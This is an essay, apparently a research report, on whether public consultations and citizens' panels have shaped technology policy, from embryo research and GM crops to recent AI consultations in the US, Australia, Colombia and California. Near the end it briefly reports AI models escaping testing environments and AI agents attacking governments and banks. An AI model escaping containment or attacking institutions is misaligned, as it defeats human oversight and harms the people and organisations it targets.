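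BioEdge quotes Warnock saying that the proposals got through Parliament only because they included a definite cut-off, beyond which keeping an embryo alive would be a criminal offence. MPs who found embryo research troubling could at least tell exactly what they were voting to allow, and courts could tell when someone had broken the law.

An American ethics board had proposed a 14-day limit in 1979. Scientists in the US came to use it as a guide, but it never became US law, so a sensible recommendation was evidently not enough to produce legislation. In Britain, by contrast, the government had commissioned the report, and six years later it put a bill before Parliament.

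Without the Warnock committee, Britain might have banned embryo research altogether. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have done so, though the bill ran out of time. The committee's report gave the government a compromise to defend while scientists spent the next few years winning MPs over. Some regulation was coming either way, and Parliament might have reached a similar compromise without the committee, but probably not with a 14-day limit.

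The limit is still in force. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says the 1990 Act has governed British fertility treatment and embryo research for more than 35 years, and wants the government to update it. In 2024, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator the Act created, recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

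### Denmark's consensus conferences

In Denmark, lay people had a regular way to advise parliament. The Danish Board of Technology, a body attached to parliament, ran "consensus conferences", in which 12 to 16 citizens spent two weekends preparing, questioned experts in public and wrote a report they all accepted. According to *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could request a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so that the report would arrive in time for the debate.

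The usual example of public engagement influencing policy is a 1987 Danish conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament decided not to fund the genetic engineering of animals in a research programme. The conference panel may have persuaded parliament, but Denmark was already wary of genetic engineering and had passed one of the world's first laws on it in 1986, so parliament might have refused the money anyway.

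Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, looked beyond single cases by surveying members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewing some of them in depth and commissioning a poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation should be understood as supporting existing processes, not replacing them. This seems a fair description of what a dozen participants can do. But the method is limited because politicians may not know what persuaded them, and those who favour consulting the public may be more likely to return a questionnaire about it.

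Lay panels also depend heavily on what experts tell them. At a 1995 conference on gene therapy, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments. In Europe, companies can't patent methods of treatment, but they can patent the drugs and other products that a treatment uses. A panel that heard only about the methods could easily conclude that patents didn't matter much. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, used a 2003 conference to study how far citizens can open expert authority to scrutiny in this kind of setting, and found limits as well as promise.

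### GM Nation?

By 2003, companies had genetically modified (GM) crops ready for British farmers, and the government had to decide whether to allow them. That summer it sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, recall that the government pledged to take lay people's views into account alongside those of its expert advisers. Gaskell (2004), in *Science policy and society*, quotes the official aim of providing "meaningful information to Government" about public opinion. Neither statement committed ministers to following the public's views.

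Anyone could attend a meeting or send in a form. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by a group that campaigns against GM food, relays the results from 36,557 forms. Of the respondents, 54% said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 2% said the crops were acceptable in any circumstances.

With so many forms, the usual margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But that figure assumes a random sample, and people who hated GM crops had a much stronger reason to fill in a form. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that only 20% of the public wanted GM crops never to be grown, but that those people were five times as likely as everyone else to respond. Their share of the forms would be

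(0.20 × 5) / (0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 56%.

A view held by one person in five would then look like the majority view, and collecting another million forms in the same way would not correct the error.

The organisers had foreseen this problem. The Open University describes ten "narrow-but-deep" groups that ran in parallel and excluded anyone who knew a lot about GM crops or was involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, near the beginning and end of the debate. The organisers reported that members started out less hostile and less certain than the people who sent in forms, and became more wary as they learned more. The groups therefore showed no majority in favour of GM crops, but they were much less opposed than the forms suggested.

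Independent researchers who studied the British GM debate for a year called it innovative but concluded that it had overestimated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues tested for self-selection in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (2005) by comparing answers on the open forms with equivalent answers from a representative sample.

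*Conduct of the GM public debate* (TSO, 2003) summarises a report in which a House of Commons committee called the debate "an opportunity missed". The government had released its economic review, its science review and the results of its field trials too late for participants to use them. The committee blamed ministers for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight" deadline.

In March 2004 the government rejected both a general ban on GM crops and general approval. It accepted one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in field trials. These decisions closely followed the trial results, which showed that the way farmers managed the beet and rape harmed wildlife more than conventional farming did, while the maize harmed it less. The government would probably have made much the same decisions without the debate, although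 public hostility may have made the conditions on maize stricter. Three weeks later the maize's developer, Bayer, dropped its plans to sell it in Britain, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

Opponents of GM crops got most of what they wanted, since British farmers grew none commercially for the next two decades. The forms don't deserve credit for this, because supermarkets had turned against GM ingredients years earlier, and a company has little reason to sell seed for a crop that few shops will buy.

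### The American forum on human enhancement

For the US National Citizens' Technology Forum in March 2008, researchers asked people to consider how nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a tiny scale, might one day improve healthy people's bodies and minds. The technology hardly existed at the time. Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* describes how 86 people on six panels around the country read background material, met face to face and took part in nine two-hour online sessions that included scientific experts. Each panel then wrote a report on its hopes, worries and recommendations, covering safety, health, the environment, fairness and government.

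A university centre published *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008), the forum's official report. The National Science Foundation paid for the work, but the report includes the usual notice that the views in it are not necessarily the foundation's. No legislature or regulator had requested the report or had to reply to it.

In NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, Cobb said the aim was to bring the public's concerns into policy while officials were still developing it. Much like the recruited groups in GM Nation?, participants became more concerned as they learned more. Cobb and his colleagues also took the forum as evidence that ordinary people could deliberate usefully on a technical subject, and it seems to have worked as an experiment in method.

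Public engagement on human enhancement probably did not change policy. Human enhancement was a loose collection of possibilities, and no American agency was about to decide whether to permit it. As with Meta's forums, a panel's concerns could still have influenced an official who read its report, even if no record shows it, but it is hard to say what that official could have done about them.

### Mitochondrial donation

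Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, carry a few genes of their own. Children inherit these genes from their mothers, and faults in them can cause severe or fatal disease. Scientists in Newcastle were developing two techniques to prevent this by moving the mother's main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The resulting child would have DNA from three people.

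British law prohibited the treatment, but in 2008 Parliament had given ministers the power to allow it by regulation, and in January 2012 they asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013) describes a five-part consultation whose parts produced conflicting results.

| Part | Who took part | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative workshops | About 30 people in each of three cities | Organisers recruited them |
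| Survey | 979 people | Organisers sought a representative sample |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses | They chose to answer |
| Open meetings | 53 people in London and 39 in Manchester | They chose to attend |
| Patient focus group | 7 people affected by mitochondrial disease | Organisers recruited them |

People in the workshops supported changing the law. Slightly more respondents to the open questionnaire opposed the techniques than supported them, often because they thought it wrong to manipulate embryos or interfere with nature. Watermeyer and Rowe trusted the workshops more, since participants there could ask questions and think for longer. That is a good reason, but another part of the explanation is that the open questionnaire had the same self-selection problem as GM Nation?, which Rowe had also helped to evaluate.

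The HFEA told the government in March 2013 that it had found general support. By July, Soubry (2013) had "largely" accepted its advice on behalf of the health department in *Mitochondria Replacement*, while acknowledging that many respondents had serious ethical reservations. HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation* (2015) records that Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015 and that they would take effect that October, three years and nine months after ministers had asked for the public's views.

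Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue* (2015) calls the public's views "crucial" to the change, but it is a government publication, and the government has an obvious interest in saying so. The consultation's sponsors commissioned the evaluation, which called the project a success, but it is more careful than *Public dialogue*. Most people Watermeyer and Rowe interviewed in spring 2013 said it was too early to judge the impact. Some participants in Cardiff doubted that anyone in government would act on what they said.

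Ministers seem to have been already inclined to allow the treatment. Parliament had created the power to do so four years before the workshops, and the first scientific review had also begun before them. The strongest evidence that the dialogue helped is that interviewees said it reassured politicians who would otherwise have found the subject too risky. In the US, which had no comparable national dialogue, Congress used a clause in a spending law for 2016 to stop regulators from approving trials. But American politics is much more divided over embryos, so the dialogue can explain only part of the difference. Without it, Britain would probably still have permitted the treatment, though perhaps later and by a smaller majority.

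### What the influential cases had in common

| Case | Timing | Who could act on the answer | Question | Commercial stakes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Before any practical use | The NIH, through its grants | How to contain experiments | Very small | Large, but almost no public involvement |
| Cambridge | Before Harvard's new laboratory opened | The city council, which set up the board | Whether and how to allow certain experiments | Very small | Clear, mostly on details and acceptance |
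| Warnock | After IVF, long before the limit affected anyone | The government, which set up the committee | Broad, but with a precise answer | Small | Large, through an expert inquiry |
| Denmark, 1987 | Before parliament settled its research funding | Parliament, through its own board | One field of technology | Moderate | Plausible |
| GM Nation? | With crops ready to sell | The government, which sponsored the debate | How people felt about GM crops | Large | Slight |
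| US forum | Years before most of the technology | Nobody in particular | What to think about human enhancement | Scattered | None visible |
| Mitochondrial donation | Shortly before the first treatments | The government, through its regulator | Whether to allow two techniques | Small | Some, mostly on acceptance |

Public engagement appears to need a sponsor with the power to decide, always or almost always, if it is to shape policy. GM Nation? had such a sponsor and still achieved little. Two differences from Cambridge probably mattered. Participants in GM Nation? gave a general opinion, whereas the Cambridge board had to make a specific decision. Companies had also spent years developing the crops, so refusing them would have been costly.

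The cases can't show how much each of these conditions contributed, because the conditions mostly occur together. In Cambridge and in the mitochondrial case, a public authority asked a specific question about something that few businesses yet depended on, and it had no other reason to ignore the answer. Separating the conditions' effects would require cases with only some of them, such as a specific question about a very profitable product.

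None of these public processes stopped a technology. In Cambridge, in the Warnock inquiry and over mitochondrial donation, the process ended by permitting roughly what scientists wanted, with safeguards. The clearest opposition came from the people who sent in forms for GM Nation?, and the government set their answer aside. The closest to a successful refusal was in Denmark in 1987, where parliament declined to fund research but did not ban it. These cases are therefore much better evidence on whether the public can attach conditions to a technology than on whether it can exercise the "greenlight" that Lazar and Pascal want.

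### Does Collingridge's dilemma fit?

Collingridge held that decisions about a technology are easy to make early, when little is known, and become harder as knowledge grows. The American forum and GM Nation? fit this view well. The forum met before anyone knew what there was to decide, while GM Nation? took place when companies were already waiting for an answer.

The 14-day limit fits only the first half of the dilemma. It was easy to impose because researchers lost nothing by it, but the committee's ignorance of future embryology did little harm. The limit rested on a moral judgement about how an embryo develops, so the committee didn't need to predict what scientists would discover or when they would be able to keep embryos alive for longer. Early decisions of this kind partly escape the dilemma, but an early rule can become as hard to change as any technology. Researchers have been able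 to approach the limit for ten years, and Parliament still hasn't changed it.

The regulation of recombinant DNA comes closest to following Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Scientists began with strict containment, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated. The Cambridge city council also returned to the subject, reactivating its review board when companies wanted to manufacture with the technique, which the original research rules weren't written to cover (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

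Mitochondrial donation challenges Collingridge's dilemma in a different way. By 2012 the science was fairly advanced and people could say quite precisely what the treatment would do, yet it was still easy to refuse. British law had prohibited it since 1990, so no clinic had sold it and no patient depended on it. A ban that Parliament can lift by regulation can keep a technology easy to refuse while scientists learn more about it. But a legal barrier doesn't do this reliably. GM crops also needed approval before farmers could grow them, and large commercial interests still formed around them.

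### What six famous cases can't show

By a generous count, public engagement or a broad inquiry had some influence in four of the six cases (treating Asilomar and Cambridge as one). Six cases are too few to estimate how often such processes work. Even if these six were a random sample of all such processes, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%.

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the Warnock report largely because it led to a law. If only 10% of processes influenced policy, but those were ten times as likely to become famous, then (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) ≈ 53% of famous cases would have influenced policy. The same selection bias affected the forms in GM Nation?, but here it affects which cases are remembered.

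The judgements about influence are uncertain too. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) observed GM Nation? from the inside but still had problems evaluating it, which they describe in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. For Cambridge and Warnock, the evidence on what would have happened otherwise is mostly a few votes and participants' memories. Five of the six cases also come from biology, and the two British processes on embryos are connected, since the second concerned a proposed exception to the law that followed the first.

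### How AGI differs

AGI would be harder for a public panel to discuss than any of these technologies, partly because experts define it in different ways and expect it next year, in several decades or never. The 2012 workshop participants discussed two techniques that scientists in Newcastle could describe step by step. Without such a clear subject, a panel on AGI risks resembling the American forum of 2008.

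The pace is also a problem. The mitochondrial regulations took nearly four years from the first request, and Warnock's limit took about eight from the committee's appointment. If AI could start to improve itself in 2027, only the Cambridge board's pace would be fast enough to be useful. The ordinance came seven months after the second hearing, partly because a single city council could both ask the question and act on the answer.

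Scientists at Asilomar could agree to limit their research partly because little money was at stake. Many of them also depended on NIH grants, so the agency could attach rules to its funding. Frontier AI developers are private companies that have raised enormous sums, and no grant-making agency has similar power over them, so the 2023 pause letter had no equivalent of the NIH to back it. The commercial stakes of AGI look much more like those of GM crops than those of mitochondrial donation.

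Rivalry between states makes refusal harder still. Soubry said the mitochondrial regulations would keep Britain at the forefront of the science, so ministers were already thinking about competition. But if another country had offered the treatment first, Britain would have lost some prestige and perhaps some patients, whereas governments fear that falling behind in AI could leave them militarily or economically weak.

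Some of the lessons still apply to AGI. Self-selection would distort an open consultation at least as badly as it distorted GM Nation?, so a government that wanted to know what the public thought would again need recruited groups or a representative survey. Withholding the evidence until after the discussion would do as much damage as it did in 2003. If anything, the risk is greater with AI, because companies hold most of the evidence and have redacted some of it.

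The 14-day limit on embryo research suggests that a public body can usefully set a limit without knowing when anyone will reach it. A rule for AI could work similarly if it applied to something inspectors could count. Amodei's proposed waiting period for much more capable models meets that condition, though regulators would have to define "much more capable". A limit on AGI itself does not meet it as long as experts can't agree on whether AGI already exists. An embryo's age is also fairly easy to determine, whereas companies can keep a powerful model to themselves for months, so inspectors would need access before they could start counting.

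## How often do governments act on public recommendations?

Governments often act on some of what a citizens' panel recommends, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they act because of the panel, either for panels in general or for panels on AI.

### Uptake and effect

Suppose a panel makes 50 recommendations and the government adopts 30. Uptake is 30/50, or 60%. But if the government would have adopted 20 of those 30 without the panel, the panel's effect is only

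(30 − 20) / 50 = 20%.

Anyone can count how many of a panel's recommendations match later government decisions. It is harder to estimate how many of those decisions the government would have made without the panel. That number may often be large, since panel members learn about a subject partly from experts and officials who know what is already planned.

The measured rate of uptake depends on how partial adoption is counted. Suppose officials carry out 12 of 50 recommendations in full and adopt weaker versions of another 18. Uptake is 24% if only full adoption counts, 42% if weaker versions get half credit, and 60% if they get full credit.

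Vague recommendations make the count even less reliable. A government can put up a web page and claim to have adopted "make AI more transparent", but it would be clear if it had failed to "publish the error rate of every system by March". A panel that writes vague recommendations may therefore score better than one that writes precise ones. A government can also raise its score by adopting only the easy proposals. If it adopts 49 of these and rejects the only one that would have changed anything, its uptake rate is 98%.

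A count of adopted recommendations can also miss some of a panel's influence. A minister might quietly drop a plan because a panel is about to examine it, or a legislator might use a panel's idea five years later.

Reports of success often come from the people who ran the process. Rose argues that public input leads to better policy and cites a finding by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that the country's reforms raised citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Tang led many of those reforms. Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and was containing COVID-19 unusually well in 2020, so trust would probably have risen a good deal without the reforms.

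### What the cross-case studies found

The most quoted figures on uptake come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Catching the Deliberative Wave* (2020) covers 289 cases of deliberation by randomly selected citizens, but has data on what happened to the recommendations in only 55. In about three-quarters of those, the authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations, and in about four in ten they had implemented all of them. In six cases they had implemented none.

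This high share leaves out the other 234 cases. If none of them passed the halfway mark, the true share would be about 15%, and if all of them did, it would be about 96%. The true share is probably well below three-quarters, since an authority that ignored its panel has little reason to record that it did so. All of these figures measure only uptake.

In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues traced what happened to 571 individual proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Many of these processes did not choose participants by lottery. Proposals were more likely to be carried out if they came from a well-designed process or from participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a budget. But the characteristics of the proposal itself mattered most. Councils were much less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive,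 challenged existing policy or had little support within the municipality.

The title suggests that councils pick the proposals they like, and they probably do. But the same pattern would appear if the participants had no influence, because a council might adopt a cheap proposal that fits existing policy and has support within the council even without a public recommendation. If a citizens' panel asked the US government to slow AI development, its proposal would currently meet none of these three conditions.

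In their 2021 review of research on the consequences of mini-publics, Vincent Jacquet and Ramon van der Does distinguish three kinds. A decision may match what a panel recommended, policymakers may have seriously considered the recommendation, or the panel may have changed how the authority makes policy in general. A match is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence of influence. Serious consideration is better evidence, but researchers usually have to look for it in interviews and minutes, and politicians may say they listened even if they didn't.

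Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts proposed a more demanding test in 2020 and tried it on a citizens' panel on transport in Brussels. They compared policymakers' positions before the panel, the panel's recommendations and the policy that followed. If the government already held a position, the panel gets no credit for creating it, though the panel may have strengthened it. This removes much of the overlap between recommendations and policy that comes from views the government already held. The test can't rule out that something else, such as an election or a rival study, changed the government's mind in the meantime.

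A proper estimate would need a comparison group. A national government could offer panels to 100 towns facing the same decision, choose 50 of them by lottery to hold one, and see whether those councils decided differently from the rest. No one seems to have published such an experiment on mini-publics.

### Ireland and France

Ireland has the most famous successes. Its Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. A later Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens and a judge considered the country's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, which went further than most commentators had expected. A parliamentary committee then recommended repealing the ban, and in May 2018, 66% of voters agreed.

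A referendum limits selective adoption, because the government has to publish a specific text and then accept the result. But the government still decides which recommendations reach the ballot, and many of the Convention's never did. Voters can also reject the ones that do. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against another of the Convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. In March 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

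Same-sex marriage was already popular when the Convention met, and pressure to change the abortion law had been building since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died after a hospital refused her a termination. Ireland would probably have changed both laws eventually. The abortion assembly seems to have had a larger effect than the Convention, because it gave cautious politicians a worked-out proposal and some evidence that ordinary people would accept it. We can only guess how much sooner the referendum came as a result.

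French President Emmanuel Macron promised that the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost at once, and his government rewrote many of the others before parliament passed a climate law in 2021. The government said it had taken up most of the proposals at least in part, whereas the environmental news site Reporterre found that about 10% had survived undiluted. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it took their work into account. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on the text.

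Even a single proposal can be hard to score. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes but could count as partial adoption. However, the finance minister had already imposed the two-and-a-half-hour rule on Air France in spring 2020 as a condition of state aid, weeks before the convention voted on its final list. The convention's members had sent the government some early ideas that April, so they may have influenced the condition, but it's also possible that the convention had almost no effect on flights.

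Governments would usually have to act on recommendations about AGI through ordinary legislation, as France did. Ireland held referendums because only voters can amend its constitution, but few countries would need a constitutional amendment to regulate AI.

### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is the fullest comparison of how governments have used public input on AI, but it covers public consultations rather than deliberation. Aaronson and Moreno studied consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They classified the respondents, examined how each government had tried to inform and reach people, and looked for evidence that officials had used the answers.

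| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Powerful AI models that anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for responses | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of those published | Individuals, 74% | Academia, 57.5% |
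| Second largest group | Firms, 24% | Firms, 9% | Private sector, 25% |
| Official result | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

Colombia gave people the least chance to contribute. Its science ministry released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the invitation. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed. Almost 80% of respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation. Only one counted as an individual, partly because the form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor answering for herself would count as academia.

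The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It said that citizens' comments had improved the document, and when Aaronson and Moreno asked for details, it replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the responses and incorporated relevant ones. But the final version kept the structure and content of the draft and didn't mark any changes. This comparison of draft and final text is the closest the study comes to measuring an effect, and it suggests a small one. (An unchanged draft could also mean that the respondents liked it, but then the consultation still had little effect.)

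In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether companies should release the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Of the three subjects, this is the closest to AGI. The agency posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. On 21 March, six days before the consultation closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency acknowledged the consultation in its final report but didn't show how the comments had influenced the report.

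The NTIA's report recommended monitoring the risks of open models without restricting them for the time being. Many of the anonymous commenters had argued strongly for open models and got much of what they wanted. But the technology industry and many academics had argued for the same thing, so the match between the decision and the comments doesn't show that the public influenced the agency. Determining whose arguments mattered would require some record of how the agency reached its decision.

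Australia did better, giving people nine weeks to respond and offering background papers. It also held three ministerial roundtables, eight other roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. During the consultation, a royal commission published its final report on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. This may have made people keener to respond. In its interim response, the government linked people's concerns to planned measures and replied to points from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, among others. It also set up a temporary expert group, which worked until the end of September 2024, to help design safeguards.

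Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none changed policy in response to the comments. They use a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide, and find that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but went no further. That seems right for Colombia and probably for the United States. It is harsh for Australia, since they also report that the government created the expert group partly in response to submissions calling for specialised oversight. The government might have appointed experts anyway, but the study doesn't show whether it would have, because it describes what governments did with comments without estimating the comments' effects.

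Aaronson and Moreno also fault all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded. In Australia, about one person in 50,000 sent a submission. But a 1% response in the United States would produce more than three million comments to read, and the extra comments could still come mostly from people with a stake in the answer, as happened in Britain's debate on GM crops. Aaronson and Moreno's complaint that the respondents were mostly insiders is more serious. They recommend advertising consultations much more widely, holding regular online town halls and explaining AI in plain language.

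India may soon provide another case. On 23 October 2026 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within weeks and said the government would seek views from citizens as well as industry. NDTV (2026) also quotes him saying that some principles "have already come up", including that people must keep control of AI agents and be able to stop systems that get out of hand. Many citizens will presumably agree, and if human control then appears in Indian policy, it will count as uptake even though Vaishnaw had settled on it before the consultation. The government could show much more clearly what the consultation changed by publishing its provisional plans first, then marking and explaining every later change.

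### Comments from people who didn't write them

Public comments can influence government decisions, at least in large numbers. An air quality agency in Southern California voted seven to five to reject fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly affected the vote.

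A public affairs consultant had organised the comments through CiviClick, which advertises its platform as AI-powered. The company denies using AI in this campaign but wouldn't explain how it had generated the comments. At least three people whose names appeared on comments told the agency they hadn't submitted them. In August 2026 California's legislature passed a bill that would prohibit people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted a government agency.

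A consultation can have a large effect without telling officials what the public thinks. An open consultation on AGI would be an obvious target for campaigns that submit responses from invented people, because so much money depends on the outcome. Choosing participants by lottery and checking their identities makes it much harder to invent them.

### Engaged California

California has gone further than most governments in trying to make deliberation routine. Its programme, Engaged California, invites residents to comment on an issue and weigh options online. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in February 2025, and the state first tried it with people affected by that winter's Los Angeles fires.

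Accounts of this pilot don't quite agree. In *California wants to hear from you*, state officials Cosio Moreno and Krumrei (2026) report over 2,500 comments and an action plan with five top needs. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 1,300 comments from more than 900 people, who weighed 19 policy options. The governor's office describes the output as 19 recommendations. If the state acted on all five top needs and nothing else, its uptake would be either 5 out of 5 or 5 out of 19, depending on which list is used.

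The opinion article claims that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" about burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. But it also says that the pilot exceeded "our expectations", so its writers were judging their own project. Newsom had already suspended some permit rules for rebuilding in January 2025, before the programme existed, so residents didn't start the move towards faster permits, though they may have pushed it further. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose California office helps to develop the programme, found both strengths and things to improve in the pilot.

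A second pilot asked state employees how to make government work better. More than 1,450 of about 247,000 employees took part, and they offered about 2,600 ideas. QOSHE's *Good news* (2026), a newspaper column, reports that the state is acting on some of them, but it is hard to tell how large a share that is.

The statewide engagement on AI opened on 7 May 2026 and asked about AI's effect on jobs and the economy. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, from the California Governor's Office, explains that anyone could contribute in the first phase, and that a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would then discuss the ideas in live forums. Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable". That is a firmer commitment than most panels on AI have had, although a department can still avoid acting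 on a finding it dislikes by calling it impracticable.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes the results, which the governor announced on 13 October. The three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of the three is mainly about jobs, which is odd given the question. They are also so broad that nearly any AI law would fit one of them.

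By then California had passed several. On 30 September Newsom signed laws on automated dismissals, layoffs and workplace surveillance. The report came out after these laws, so it can't have caused them, but officials could have read the comments as they arrived over the summer. On 18 November he released another set of proposals, which would require independent testing of AI models and let the state order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design better AI. Four experts on a panel Newsom had convened that autumn drew up these proposals, though a future review could count them as a response to the public because they fit the public's themes.

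### A law on deliberation

On 19 September, before the AI engagement had reported, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2103, which makes Engaged California a permanent state programme from January 2027. The bill was easy to support because legislators were agreeing to hear from the public on subjects that they or the governor's administration would choose. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2103 (Irwin)* (2026) lists no opposition, and the Assembly's final vote was 79–0.

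*AB 2103* (GovBuddy, 2026) includes sensible safeguards against some of the ways an organiser can bias a process. Outside organisations may help pay for a deliberation, but they can't choose its topic or take part. Only the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the head of the state's Government Operations Agency can select topics. Each topic must define a clear problem, and the government must reasonably be able to act on the outcome, so "When will AGI arrive?" would not qualify.

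The programme can hold deliberations only if the legislature provides money, another state body uses its own money, or the governor declares a state of emergency. State agencies must help with outreach and supply data, but they don't have to reply to the recommendations. In that respect, this law is weaker than the promise that members of the Snohomish County assembly received.

Its best feature is a yearly report to the legislature. The report must list every recommendation and record whether the government implemented those from earlier years and whether they helped with the problem. This would give researchers a record of failures, which the OECD's figures mostly lack, as well as successes. It would still show only whether the government did what was recommended, not whether it acted because of the deliberation. The state could get much closer to measuring that effect by recording what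 each agency already planned before the deliberation began, which would take very little effort.

### Has public opinion moved AI law by another route?

Politicians can learn from polls, without a citizens' panel, that voters are worried about AI. Legislators across the 50 American states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 145 became law (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Public concern probably explains some of this activity, but it can't easily explain why one bill passes and another fails.

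California's "No Robo Bosses Act" prohibits employers from relying solely on automated software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on such software must have a person check the decision and notify the worker, according to the National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill with the same nickname in October 2025 and signed this one less than a year later.

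Public opinion had shifted in the meantime, with more Americans telling Quinnipiac pollsters that AI would reduce the number of jobs. But unions had campaigned for the law in both years, and the sponsors had revised the bill after the veto. Newsom also had his own reasons. He was about to leave office, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that many people expect him to run for president.

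The lobbying explanation has good support, since Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, describes that day's signings as a list of things unions had asked for. How much the unions won is debatable, because "most" is in the headline, while the article's web address, which probably preserves an earlier headline, has "only some". Lobbying and public opinion also overlap, since unions win more easily when voters agree with them and campaign partly by persuading voters.

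Incidents explain the November proposals better than public opinion does. Newsom convened the experts after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the official announcement in Random Lengths News, refers to dozens of cases in which AI models escaped from testing environments. One proposal would give companies 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days. A week later, Newsom wanted legislators to act within 30 days, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026). The public had wanted AI to slow down for years without prompting such urgency, although that pressure may have made politicians readier to respond once something went wrong.

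Colorado, by contrast, had repealed and replaced its AI Act by June 2026. Participants in Stanford's deliberative poll had discussed the act's proposals only about eight months earlier. Technology companies had lobbied against the original act, though Rose cites polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans said AI regulation was urgent. Broad support for regulation was evidently not enough to protect a law that few voters had heard of.

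Research on American politics in general gives mixed evidence on whether policy follows public opinion. Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence after accounting for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups. But average and affluent people usually want the same things, so it is hard to separate their influence with this method. Lax and Phillips (2012) compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority only about half the time. Caughey and Warshaw (2018) followed the states from 1936 to 2014 and found that policy does move towards opinion, but through small changes that add up over many years, which may be too slow for AI.

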